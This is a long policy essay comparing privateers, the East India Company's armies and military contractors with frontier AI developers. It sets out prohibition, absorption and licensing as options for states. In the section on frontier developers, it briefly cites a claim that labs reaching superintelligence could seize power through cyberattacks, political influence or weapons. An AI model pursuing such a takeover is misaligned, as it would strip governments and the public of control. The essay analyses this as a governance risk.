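# Banning, taking over or licensing: what states did with privateers, company armies and military contractors, and what they could do with frontier AI developers

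## Three ways a state can deal with private holders of dangerous power

For much of modern history, private people and companies held a large share of the world's armed force, often with a government's approval. A privateer was a privately owned armed ship that a government authorized, through a commission called a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships in wartime. A chartered company was a trading company with powers of government granted by royal charter or statute, often including the power to raise troops. The best-known example is the English East India Company, founded in 1600. The closest modern equivalents of both are private military contractors, companies that sell armed protection, training or other military services.

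States have banned private holders of dangerous power, taken them over or licensed them. The powers that signed the Declaration of Paris gave up privateering in 1856, Britain took over the East India Company's armies after 1858, and since the 1990s some governments have required military contractors to hold licenses. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently returned to this history because a few companies now build systems that could become dangerous and that no government runs.

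### Prohibition, absorption and regulated licensing

Under prohibition, the state forbids all private actors from carrying on the activity. Under absorption, the state takes over the private holder's people, assets and functions and runs them itself. Under regulated licensing, the activity stays private but requires a state permit, which carries conditions and which the state can withdraw. The three routes differ in who may carry on the activity, who owns the means (ships and guns, say), and who decides how to use them.

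| Route | Who may carry on the activity | Who owns the means | Who decides how to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No private actor | The private owner, unless the state also confiscates them | The owner, but only for other purposes |
| Absorption | The state | The state | The state |
| Regulated licensing | Private actors with a permit | The permit holder | The permit holder, within the permit's conditions |

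These options are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. Prohibition applies to private holders, so the state can still use the power itself unless the ban covers the state too. For example, a government that commissions no privateers can send its navy after enemy merchant ships. A ban on privateering also leaves the ships intact, and their owners may go back to carrying cargo.

Licensing depends on the power to withdraw the permit. A government has less power under an ordinary purchase contract, because it can stop paying a company whose conduct it dislikes, but the company can then sell the same service to somebody else.

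Ownership and decision can also come apart, as a quarrel of early 2026 showed. Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no such limits. According to Leavy (2026), who runs an AI consultancy, officials discussed invoking the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government exert control over domestic industry in a national security crisis. Leavy called this a form of "digital nationalization". By the definitions above it would have fallen short of absorption, since Anthropic would have kept its staff and its computers and lost only the last word on their use. (The reverse happens too: a state can buy a company and leave the old managers to run it much as before.)

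Anthropic refused the demand. The president then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued, according to an essay by the historian William Dalrymple for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled* (2026).

A state can also use two routes at once. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on the governance of AI, that British law licensed work on human embryos but banned experiments on them more than two weeks after fertilization. A government can likewise license military companies that guard buildings and ban those that fight wars. It can also treat parts of a single company differently. Dalrymple notes that when Britain wound up the East India Company's rule in India, the company's army passed to the Crown, while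 the government disbanded its navy.

A state can also move from one route to another. The East India Company began with a charter that authorized it to found colonies and wage war, which is close to a license with very loose conditions. Parliament tightened the conditions with the Regulating Act of 1773, and the state absorbed the company in 1858. An individual sailor's status could change much faster. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties*, a review of the standard book on the topic, quotes a passage about a ruler's subject who holds a privateering commission, loses it a year later and so becomes a pirate, and within six months has an amnesty and a new commission.

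### The state's monopoly of force, and how recent it is

All three routes assume that the state is entitled to decide the matter. The classic statement of that claim is *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in which the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. Weber added that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it. The monopoly therefore does not reserve force for soldiers and police, although people often read it that way. A licensed armed company is compatible with it, provided that the company's right to use force really comes from the license and the state can revoke that license.

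Weber also described how states gained their monopoly on legitimate force. In his account, the modern state begins when a monarch expropriates the people who own the means of administration, warfare and finance in their own right, much as the capitalist enterprise grew by expropriating independent producers. In this report's terms, that is absorption on a very large scale. A fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation* includes his remark that in the past widely varied institutions, starting with the kin group, had treated physical force as quite normal.

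The definition covers only force inside a state's own territory, but privateers and company armies mostly operated outside it. Janice Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), studied such external force over roughly six centuries and found that the state monopoly on it is distinctively modern. Until well into the nineteenth century, private actors supplied much of the violence in world politics. States mostly accepted the practice and even sanctioned it, according to a summary of her argument on the blog Posthegemony (2006).

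Governments authorized private force partly for financial reasons. As Laboratorium explains, a government that commissioned privateers made no upfront investment, whereas an army cost a great deal before it did anything. But privateers tended to turn pirate when the war ended, and chartered companies sometimes fought the states that had chartered them. In response, governments first stopped authorizing private force and then moved to eliminate it. The order mattered because states could hardly agree to treat every pirate as an outlaw while each kept some useful raiders of its own.

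Posthegemony dates the change to the mid-nineteenth century at the earliest, while Laboratorium dates it to about 1900. Both are probably right, because the practices ended one at a time. At the end of the century, more than thirty years after the Declaration of Paris, Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company still had a private army and a royal charter to raise police, control taxation and establish courts, according to Fair Observer's *Corporate Power From Armies and Cannons to AI*.

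Thomson classified private force by who makes the decisions, who owns the means (labor as well as capital), and whether a market or an authority allocates the force. The first two match the questions about decision and ownership above. The third has drawn the sharpest criticism. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, objects that early modern Europe had no separate "market" that could supply force. Kings regarded the state as something like a family estate, commerce and politics were not separate, and merchants who needed protection at sea got it however they could. He argues that sorting such people into "state" and "private" imposes a later division on a period that lacked it.

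Mabee also explains the decline of private violence differently from Thomson, who focuses mainly on states and their authority. He emphasizes economics: navies grew strong enough to protect merchant shipping, trade between empires replaced trade monopolies, and industrial capitalism made plunder a less sensible way to get rich. On this view, privateering lost its legitimacy because governments and merchants had less use for it. Mabee warns that without this context it is "all too easy to overdraw lessons from the past". The warning applies with some force to AI, because if states gave up private violence when it stopped being useful, we can learn rather little from the precedents about an activity whose usefulness to the state is still growing.

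### The frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Leavy listed the Chinese ones in February 2026 as Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and Alibaba belongs on the list too. The group has no exact boundary because nobody has defined how near a company's models must be to the highest capability, and one strong release can bring another company into the group.

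The means here are data centers full of specialized chips and, above all, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Nearly all of this is in private hands. Chesterman points out that the research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked.

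One reason to compare frontier AI developers with armed companies is what their models may become able to do. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than the officials who regulate it, and that if they achieved superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), they could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. Other writers point to whole countries' dependence on a few suppliers. *The Invisible Charter* (2026) argues that frontier laboratories are repeating the East India Company's shift from trade to de facto government, because they place their systems in countries that cannot audit, replicate or refuse them.

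Leavy prefers the comparison with privateers. In his version, frontier companies may pursue profit only as long as their computing power and models serve the state, and the Pentagon used its ultimatum to Anthropic to remind them of that condition. He expects the arrangement to be temporary, since states have always built their own navies in the end. The choice of comparison matters because the East India Company brings to mind a company that grew too strong for its government, while privateers bring to mind a government that hires out its fighting until it can do without the help. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, allow for both possibilities. They classify dealings between states and AI companies by whether each side strengthens or weakens the other, and object to earlier work that treats the relationship simply as a contest. Thomson's history gives them some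 support, since a letter of marque strengthened both the shipowner and the crown.

The comparison is disputed. Its most prominent defender is Dalrymple, who has written four books on the East India Company. He concedes that today's technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, but he argues that they control choke points of the world economy, spend heavily on politics and have influenced battles, as Musk did when he declined to enable Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea in 2022. Much of his evidence concerns satellites, chips and cloud computing. He discusses frontier models mainly in connection with Pentagon contracts and the quarrel with Anthropic, so his case is stronger for large technology companies in general than for AI developers.

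Coroado, in a 2023 paper on states and big technology companies that Singh and Reuel discuss, doubts that such companies will replace states, because their economic power is not necessarily aimed at political power and cannot necessarily substitute for it. The East India Company, by contrast, did replace a state over much of India. Coroado accepts that great wealth may let companies capture political power or sometimes ignore it, so she is closer to Dalrymple on the danger than on the analogy. Indy Johar, quoted on the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Company-State*, takes a position somewhere between them. He calls the East India Company a "useful historical rhyme" and says the power of modern corporations lies in the systems that governments depend on.

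### Four proposals for frontier AI

Chesterman draws a policy option straight from the history. He treats the British takeover of 1858 as a precedent for nationalizing the most powerful AI companies, something he finds conceivable if their systems became essential to national security or economic stability and oversight proved too weak, though he sees no appetite for it at present. It is one of four main proposals for what a state might do:

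- **Nationalization:** the state acquires ownership or a controlling share of an existing AI company.
- **A joint government project:** one state or several set up a public or public-private body to build advanced AI.
- **Licensing:** a developer needs a state permit to train or release frontier models, and the state can attach conditions to the permit and withdraw it.
- **A capability ban:** the state, alone or by agreement with others, forbids anyone to build or deploy AI systems above a stated level of ability, or above an amount of computing power that serves as a proxy for it.

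## Banning privateers: the Declaration of Paris of 1856

Governments licensed privateering for several centuries before they banned it, and by the end the license came with many legal rules. By 1856 some states no longer needed privateers but others still relied on them, which explains much of the dispute over the ban.

### How a letter of marque worked

Letters of marque date from the twelfth century and began as a remedy for theft. A merchant who had lost goods to foreigners could ask his ruler for permission to recover the value from specified people. In wartime, rulers began to issue letters valid against any enemy ship, and the applicant no longer needed a grievance of his own.

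A shipowner who wanted a wartime letter of marque applied to the government with a description of his ship. He also posted a bond, a sum he could lose if his captain broke the rules. In the War of 1812 the United States required $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men. The owner then received the letter, with instructions on which ships and flags the captain could lawfully attack.

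The captain then had to catch a merchant ship and get it to port. Privateers sailed with large crews so they could put some men aboard a captured ship and keep hunting with the rest, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Maritime Security*.

A privateer had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, a court of admiralty that decided whether the capture was lawful. According to TRT World's *'Pirates' of the Caribbean*, if the court approved, he received the ship and its cargo and could sell them, and the owners and crew of his own ship divided the money. If the capture broke the terms of the letter, the court gave the captured ship back, and the privateer risked being condemned as a pirate.

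Prize courts let the state control privateers through their profits. A captain at sea could ignore his instructions, but he could not lawfully sell a captured ship or its cargo until a judge had reviewed the case. These judgments also mattered abroad, because the ships and cargoes often belonged to foreigners. Steigelman, in *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law*, argues that the usual history of international law leaves out how much of that law prize courts developed.

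The low upfront cost of privateers mattered a great deal to governments, which were bad at collecting taxes until late in the nineteenth century. Investors paid for the ship and the guns, and the crew earned prize money only if they captured something. Sailors were easy to find because war made fishing and ordinary trade too dangerous, and Mabee notes that men went privateering mainly because they lacked other work. The economist Alexander Tabarrok, in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, calls the system contracting out rather than full privatization, since the government set the incentives and the limits. He credits privateers with helping to win the American Revolution and the War of 1812, when Congress issued roughly 500 letters of marque.

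France relied on privateers most heavily when it could least afford a battle fleet. In the 1690s it turned to attacking English and Dutch trade, and even lent royal ships to private raiders. The raiders captured many vessels, but according to Mabee, English trade was growing fast enough to offset much of the loss. The English also used privateers, but relied mainly on their battle fleet.

States took a long time to gain control over privateers. Elizabeth I's captains, Francis Drake and Walter Raleigh among them, mixed licensed raids with plain piracy, and the Crown repeatedly had to make excuses for them. By about 1700 the line between privateer and pirate was much clearer, partly because prize courts policed it. The states that met in Paris in 1856 were therefore giving up a licensing system that had become stricter over time, rather than a lawless trade.

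### The four rules and the bargain between them

Britain and France fought the Crimean War of 1853–56 as allies, but they had incompatible habits at sea. Britain traditionally seized enemy goods that it found on neutral ships, and France seized neutral goods that it found on enemy ships. In 1854 each suspended its own practice for the length of the war, and both agreed to issue no letters of marque. When the peace congress met in Paris, the powers turned this wartime arrangement into permanent law. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the declaration on April 16, 1856. It has four rules:

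- Privateering "is, and remains, abolished", in the words that *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a chapter on the later American attempt to join, reprints.
- A neutral flag protects enemy goods on board, except contraband (weapons and other goods that help an enemy fight).
- Neutral goods on an enemy ship are safe from capture, again except contraband.
- A blockade is binding only if it is effective, which means that the blockading force is strong enough really to close the coast.

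Three of these rules protect neutral trade, and Britain had resisted such protection for centuries. Historians have had trouble explaining why it signed. The historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer, in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), argues that Britain accepted broader rights for neutrals in exchange for the end of privateering. He describes privateering as the linchpin of American strategy for a war with Britain.

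The package also explains why so many other states joined. The declaration was open to any state, which was new, and 55 eventually became parties. They had to accept all four rules, so a small trading state that wanted protection for its cargoes also had to give up privateers. Most of them could accept this easily. Hattendorf (2015) writes in *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, a review of Lemnitzer's book on the subject, that most countries had largely forgotten privateering by then.

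The declaration "abolished" privateering only in wars between its members, so a member at war with a state that had not joined could still commission privateers. Governments promised to stop issuing letters of marque, but the declaration created no new crime of privateering for sailors.

### Why a strong navy gained and a weak one lost

In the 1850s Britain and the United States had the two largest merchant fleets in the world, and a war between them was a real possibility. Britain also had the strongest navy, but no navy could guard every British cargo on every ocean. The United States had a small navy, but it could quickly convert merchant ships into privateers and send them to attack British trade. Hattendorf calls these ships America's main strategic weapon.

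The declaration banned privateering but still allowed warships to capture enemy merchant ships and the enemy-owned cargoes aboard them. This meant that a country with a hundred warships gave up very little. The ban mattered much more to a country that planned to improvise its navy from merchant ships, because it removed most of that country's ability to hurt a stronger enemy at sea.

The American secretary of state, William Marcy, objected that his government kept no great navy and would have to rely on commissioned merchant ships in a war, so the ban would favor the European naval powers. But he offered to give up privateering if the other powers would make all private property at sea, apart from contraband, immune from capture. Under this proposal, which became known as the Marcy amendment, navies would also have had to leave merchant ships alone.

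This was a clever offer because it applied the moral case against plunder to the people making it. If it was barbarous for a private captain to seize a merchant's cargo, it was hard to see why a naval captain should be free to do so. The offer would also have deprived Britain of one of the main uses of its fleet. The merchants of Bremen, a German port city, campaigned for the idea, and Hattendorf reports that the campaign nearly isolated Britain. But the British held out, the powers did not all accept the amendment, and in 1857 the United States declined to join the declaration.

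The United States was defending its own interest as much as Britain was. It had a large merchant fleet, so immunity for private property would have suited it well. But Marcy was right that the strongest naval power was proposing to ban a weapon it hardly needed. Treaties to ban superintelligent AI would differ, because the leading states would be giving up something in which they are ahead.

### What the holdouts did

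Besides the United States, the countries that had not joined included Spain, Mexico, China, Venezuela and Bolivia. With so many countries outside it, the ban might have collapsed in the first serious war. That was the American Civil War, which began in 1861. Lemnitzer notes in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War* that neither side had joined the treaty.

The Confederacy had almost no navy. It accepted the declaration's other rules but kept the right to commission privateers and began issuing letters of marque. The United States now had a large merchant fleet and a weak enemy that could license raiders, which was the position Britain had feared for itself. This is the obvious reason the American view of the ban had changed within five years. Washington promptly offered to join the declaration. It regarded the South as part of its own territory, so it could argue that its signature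 bound the Confederates too and that Europe should treat their privateers as outlaws. According to Hattendorf, Washington withdrew the offer once it became clear that Britain and France would not attack Southern privateers.

Confederate privateers did not last long, although the declaration did not bind the Confederacy. Lemnitzer argues that this was because the declaration had closed most of the world's ports to privateers. They needed ports to make repairs, take on supplies and, above all, sell their prizes. Neutral ports would not take the prizes, and the Union blockade made the South's own ports hard to reach. The ban therefore worked even on holdouts, by making privateering hard to profit from, without anybody having to hunt down the ships.

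The South did most of its later damage to Union trade with naval cruisers. The best known, the *Alabama*, was built in a British shipyard and burned most of the merchant ships it caught. The ban did not apply to it because it was a commissioned warship. The United States demanded compensation from Britain for letting the ship be built, and in 1872 arbitrators awarded $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders. An article for the Center for Maritime Strategy uses the episode as a warning against reviving privateers, because the British government, not the shipbuilders, paid the award. The parallel is loose, since the *Alabama* was not a privateer, but the point about who pays also applies to privateers.

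The ban removed private raiders but did little to protect merchant ships, which remained targets after 1856. In the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, the two sides came close to setting a precedent for Marcy's principle by sparing each other's trade. Prussia also began its war with France in 1870 by sparing enemy trade. But French warships chased German merchant ships as far as American waters, and Germans considered the French blockade illegal under the declaration. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, concluded that French violations gave him an unlimited right to attack French trade in reprisal. Hattendorf says that Germany used this reading of the law again to justify unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

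### The volunteer fleets

In July 1870 Prussia also tried to use private ships without calling them privateers. It invited shipowners to lend vessels to a volunteer naval force. The owners would recruit the crews, but the men would wear naval uniform, come under naval discipline and sail under the naval flag. The government promised bounties for destroying French warships. France complained to Britain that this was privateering under another name. The British government's lawyers disagreed, because the ships would be under the Prussian navy's command. None of the ships went into action.

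Russia went further in 1878, when war with Britain looked likely. Public donations paid for a fleet of fast steamers that carried cargo and passengers in peacetime and could serve as cruisers in war. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, two of these ships, the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*, left the Black Sea as merchant vessels, then raised the naval flag and began stopping neutral ships in the Red Sea. Britain protested strongly, and Russia ordered them to stop.

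Under both schemes, private people could supply the money and the ships as long as the navy gave the orders. The Second Hague Peace Conference of 1907 adopted roughly the same test. Under its convention on converted merchant ships, a ship counts as a warship only if the state commands it directly, its captain holds a government commission and its crew is under naval discipline. The naval historian Michael J. Crawford writes that the convention was meant to reaffirm the abolition of privateering. The delegates could not agree on whether a merchant ship could become a warship on the high seas, as the Russian steamers had done.

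The United States stayed out of the Hague convention as well. Crawford notes that it last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812 but long refused to renounce the power by treaty. But when it went to war with Spain in 1898, it announced that it would follow the Declaration of Paris. Spain, which had not joined the declaration either, said that it would respect the rules but expressly reserved the right to issue letters of marque. Both countries put merchant ships under naval officers and used them as auxiliary cruisers, which left them little use for privateers even though they had kept the legal right to commission them.

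### Diplomacy, sovereignty and economics

Lemnitzer explains the declaration in terms of power. The abstract of his book *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) calls it an "aggressive and successful British move" against the main American weapon. On his evidence, the idea of a ban first came up in 1853, and British statesmen then used the treaty to isolate the United States and push it into accepting the ban. Thomson instead treats the end of privateering as one part of the long change in which states monopolized force abroad and accepted responsibility for violence that came from their territory.

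The two accounts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Thomson's argument can explain why privateering became harder to defend over several centuries, but not why the ban came in 1856, in a package with neutral rights and over American objections. Lemnitzer explains the date and terms very well, but has more difficulty explaining why privateers did not return after British naval supremacy ended. The *Alabama* award fits Thomson's argument better, because Britain paid for attacks by a ship built in a British shipyard, even though the ship was not a privateer.

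Mabee adds an economic explanation that both accounts lack. Thomson deliberately left the world economy out of hers, and Mabee argues that this hides what privateers were for. When states tried to enrich themselves by taking each other's trade, plunder was a normal part of commerce and war. Once trade became more profitable than raiding, merchants stopped arming their own ships and accepted the navy's protection and the taxes and regulation that came with it.

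Mabee's evidence comes mostly from 1650 to 1750, a century before the declaration, and he acknowledges that privateering flourished until the nineteenth century despite a stronger Royal Navy. His argument explains why Britain and most of continental Europe could give up privateers with little loss, but it does not cover the United States, which still expected to need them. Lemnitzer's account is more useful for that case. It suggests that a ban can succeed while the practice is still useful to somebody, provided that the states that have lost interest in it control the ports.

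### Attempts to bring letters of marque back

The US Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque, and members of Congress keep proposing to use it. TRT World lists earlier proposals by Ron Paul, to target Somali pirates, and Lance Gooden, to seize Russian assets. Republicans have made three such proposals in the Congress elected in 2024.

Representative Tim Burchett introduced the Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025 in February of that year, and Senator Mike Lee introduced a Senate version in December. The bill would let private Americans seize cartel members and their property outside American waters, according to Losey's *Could there be modern pirates in the US*. Representative David Schweikert's bill of August 2025 targets scam farms, compounds where workers, often under coercion, defraud people by phone and online. Combs (2026) reports in *Modern-day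 privateers* that it defines these frauds against Americans as acts of war. A software developer whom Combs interviewed made the traditional case for privateers, that the United States "would get more capability for less".

Lee's Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, introduced on July 15, 2026, with a House version from Burchett, copies the old license most closely. Private hackers could attack foreigners whom the president holds responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, but could not knowingly target US citizens. They would have to log everything they did and post a bond, which they would lose if they broke the terms of the letter. The president could claim up to 15 percent of the assets they recovered to fund bounties. These details come from *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), a press release from Lee's office.

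The press release lists no equivalent of the prize court, though. It says instead that nobody could sue the holder of a letter over actions the letter authorized. Leaving out the court is a large omission, because it decided whether a privateer had taken the right ship before he could profit from it. Mistakes are at least as likely online, where attackers routinely work through other people's computers.

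None of these proposals has come close to passing. The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists the referral to the House Foreign Affairs Committee as the latest action on Burchett's cartel bill. In July 2026, Lee's cartel bill had not advanced and his cyber bill had just gone to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. Hardy (2026) judged in *Missed the Marque* that the cyber bill was "going nowhere" by August.

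That month a presidential memorandum created another way to use private hackers. Companies would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups as agents of the federal government. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security would have to approve each action. Companies would undergo vetting, and the government could require a bond of at least $1 million. The press called them "cyber privateers", but Hardy points out that the memorandum never mentions letters of marque or prizes. It relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for law enforcement, which no court has yet extended to private companies. It also excludes hackers with links to foreign states and offers companies no apparent financial incentive, so Hardy doubts that good companies will sign up.

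The administration used the law it already had, and nothing suggests that it was worried about the 1856 treaty. The episode does show that a government can use an ordinary contract to get much of what governments once wanted from privateers, without reopening the question of letters of marque.

The ban on raiding for profit under a state commission has held up well, even in a country that never joined the treaty. After Somali piracy surged in 2008, many governments allowed merchant ships to carry private armed guards. An essay for E-International Relations concludes that the norm against privateers is collapsing, but this goes too far, because the guards protect the ships that hire them and have no right to capture other ships.

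The American bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees. The sponsors would therefore have to reintroduce any lapsed bills before committees that the other party controls.

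## Taking over the East India Company's armies after 1858

Britain could give up privateers in 1856 without losing much, because it had a navy. It had no substitute for the East India Company's armies, which held most of the Indian subcontinent, so it took over the soldiers when it ended the Company's rule in 1858. Parliament had spent the previous eighty-five years moving powers from the Company to the state, and control of the army was the last power it moved.

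### How Parliament tightened its control

The Company became a territorial power in 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Courtenay Ilbert writes in his legal history *Government of India* that from then until 1858 the Company shared sovereignty with the Crown "in diminishing proportions".

Parliament first intervened in 1773, when the Company was short of money. A banking crisis in 1772 had made the Bank of England and other lenders reluctant to extend its credit. Leading politicians thought the Company too important to fail, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), which compares it with SpaceX. The Regulating Act put Bengal under a governor-general and a council of four, who could outvote him. Parliament named the first five men and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence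 from India. But the directors chose the later governors-general, and the Company kept its trade, its revenues and its troops.

Ten years later, in 1783, the government proposed a more drastic reform, which would have replaced the Company's management with a council appointed by ministers. The Company answered that its Indian territories were its own property, although the British state had spent enormous sums on the naval and military operations that protected them. The House of Lords rejected the bill and the ministry fell. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that the milder act of 1784 passed only with the Company's assent.

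That act created the Board of Control, a committee of up to six privy counsellors (senior advisers to the Crown) who oversaw the Company's civil, military and revenue business. The board could send orders on war and diplomacy through a secret committee of the Company's directors, which had to pass them on to India. A minister in London could therefore start or stop a war in India, while the Company still recruited and paid the men who fought it and appointed their officers.

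The Company's privileges ran for fixed terms, usually of twenty years, and Parliament asked for more at each renewal. In 1813 it opened the general trade with India to other merchants and left the Company exclusive rights only to the tea trade and the trade with China. It also declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories and required royal approval for the highest appointments. But the military terms were fairly favourable to the Company. *Government of India* records that Parliament normally required the Company to pay for no more than 20,000 royal troops. Parliament also confirmed that the Company's governments in India could write military law for their Indian soldiers and hold courts-martial.

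In 1833 Parliament told the Company to stop trading and wind up its commercial business, but let it govern India for another twenty years in trust for the Crown. The preamble to the *Government of India Act, 1833* records that the Company consented to this. It was now a company in little more than name, and it had a very large army. In 1853 Parliament opened the Company's civil service to competitive examination and renewed its powers without a fixed term, until Parliament "should otherwise provide".

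Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute the slow pace of reform to dependence and rivalry. Britain feared losing ground to other European powers if it curbed the Company, and at one point nearly a quarter of members of Parliament (MPs) held Company stock. They conclude that states reformed such companies only once the consequences of inaction had become hard to ignore. This fits 1773 and 1858 well, but 1813 and 1833 less well. The Company's charter expired periodically, which gave Parliament regular chances to act without waiting for a disaster. Parliament acted on that timetable in 1813 and 1833, and in 1833 it did so after careful inquiries into how the Company governed.

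### The armies and the rebellion of 1857

In 1857 the Company paid about 280,000 soldiers, of whom about 45,000 were Europeans, according to George Chesney's *Indian Polity*. Somewhat more than half of the Europeans belonged to royal regiments that served in India at the Company's expense. The rest were the Company's own men, recruited in Europe. The Company had three separate armies, for Bengal, Madras and Bombay, and most of their soldiers were Indian infantrymen, known as sepoys. World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny* notes that from 1765 only Britons could hold officer rank. Indians could become subedars and jemadars, the so-called native officers, but even the most junior British officer outranked them.

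The rebellion began in the Bengal Army after a rumor spread that the grease on new rifle cartridges contained cow and pig fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. In late April 1857, eighty-five cavalrymen at Meerut, a garrison town near Delhi, refused a firing drill, and the army court-martialled them. On May 10 the Indian troops there mutinied and killed their British officers, as Cambridge University Press' *A madness ate into all the army* (2025) recounts.

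Within six weeks, nearly half the Bengal Army's regular Indian units had mutinied, wholly or in part, or been disbanded by the British. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, counts 39 of the army's 74 infantry regiments in this group, and the British had disarmed another 13. Most of the Madras and Bombay armies stayed loyal.

Historians disagree about the cause of the mutiny. Two well-known Indian histories of 1957, by S. N. Sen and R. C. Majumdar, treat the defence of religion as the main cause. David argues that the soldiers' main grievances were professional, and that they used caste as a cover for complaints about pay, promotion and their officers. His best evidence is what the regiments did after they mutinied. Many kept their ranks and discipline, and Indian officers took over the posts British officers had held. At Lucknow the officers demanded double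 pay and insisted that the army choose the new king's chief minister.

David also draws on the historian Dirk Kolff, who showed that Indian soldiers had traditionally moved from one employer to another. By 1857 the Company dominated the market for soldiers so completely that a soldier who wanted a different employer had to overthrow the Company. This explains the mutiny better than it explains why so many civilians joined in, although David thinks there would hardly have been a civilian revolt without the mutiny.

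On either account, the Company had lost control of its own force. Its directors never threatened to turn their army on Britain, though this is the danger people usually have in mind when they compare AI companies with the East India Company. The state had to win back control with royal troops, whose number in India rose from 28,000 in 1852 to about 90,000 during the rebellion.

### What the Act of 1858 transferred

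Parliament ended the Company's rule on August 2, 1858, while the Indian Rebellion was still going on. *An Act for the better Government of India* transferred the Company's territories, governing powers and revenues to the Queen. A secretary of state took over the work of the directors and the Board of Control. The Company's armed forces became the Queen's Indian forces, with the same pay, pensions and terms of service as before.

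The takeover left most of the Company's people in place. The clerks and secretaries of its London office and of the Board of Control became the new minister's staff. Officials in India could still make the appointments they had made before. A fifteen-member Council of India advised the minister, and the outgoing directors chose seven of its members from among current and former directors. He could overrule the council on most questions, but had to record his reasons if a majority objected to a decision. He could send urgent orders without consulting it and keep secret ones from it entirely.

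Ministers had supervised the East India Company since 1784, and it was one of the most closely regulated companies of its time. The rebellion still happened, so close state supervision did not guarantee that the Company would manage its soldiers well. Marcuzzi and Terzi write that Britain took direct control after the costs of "unregulated corporate power" had become too large, but "unregulated" hardly describes the Company.

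The shareholders did well out of the takeover, on terms that Parliament had set in 1833. They received an annual dividend of 10.5 percent on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, paid from the revenues of India. Parliament could end the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock, or £12 million, a price at which the dividend was a 5.25 percent return. The Company paid £2 million into a fund that was to grow to £12 million at compound interest, which would take about 46 years at 4 percent. The dividend continued after 1858, and Parliament redeemed the stock and dissolved the Company under an act of 1873. Forty years of dividends came to about £25 million, on top of the redemption price. These sums would buy little of a leading AI company, but the method is interesting because Parliament had settled the price 25 years before the takeover and did not have to bargain over it during a rebellion.

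### The White Mutiny

Parliament had not asked the Company's European soldiers whether they wanted to serve the Queen. On November 1, 1858, the governor-general, Lord Canning, read the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad and congratulated the European cavalrymen present on joining the royal forces. Brereton notes in *The White Mutiny* that the congratulations were premature because a royal commission was still debating the terms.

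The soldiers argued that they had enlisted with the Company, so the Crown should either pay them a new bounty or discharge them. They had some reason to expect a discharge. When the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, introduced his India bill in February 1858, he told the House of Commons that soldiers who disliked the transfer would "in common justice" be entitled to one. He lost office before the bill could pass, and the next government's act contained no such promise. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP named William Vansittart told the Commons that a lawyer in Calcutta had copied out Palmerston's words and sent them to the troops at Meerut.

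In 1859 the protest spread through Meerut, Allahabad, Berhampore and other stations. That July the secretary of state for India, Sir Charles Wood, told the Commons that the men's claim was "totally unfounded" and that they had forgotten their oath (Hansard). Stanley, in *White mutiny*, a thesis on the Bengal regiments, takes the men more seriously, tracing their protest to the customs of a distinct military community and to ideas about rights and work that they had brought from Britain. Lord Clyde, the commander-in-chief in India, could not decide whether to call it a "strike or mutiny", and it had features of both.

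The government gave way and offered the men their discharge. About 11,000 of the roughly 24,000 European soldiers in the Company's former force accepted, or 46 percent, according to Wood's figures in Hansard for June 12, 1860. A magazine article of the period on Dickens Journals Online slightly exaggerates in saying that a majority left. An MP complained in Hansard that the army's recruiting officers were waiting to re-enlist the discharged men when they landed in Britain. According to Hansard, Wood said in August 1860 that the men who stayed had been credited with two years' extra service.

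The protest also changed what the government did with the force. Wood had planned to keep a separate European army for India, equal to two-fifths of the minimum European force there. But half the existing force had now gone home, and supporters of a separate army wanted at least 40,000 men, so he would have had to raise most of it from scratch. Reports from India had also alarmed him. Sir William Mansfield, a senior general, wrote that no experienced soldier in the Bengal artillery had warned his officers of what was coming. He considered this conspiracy more thorough than the sepoys' in 1857.

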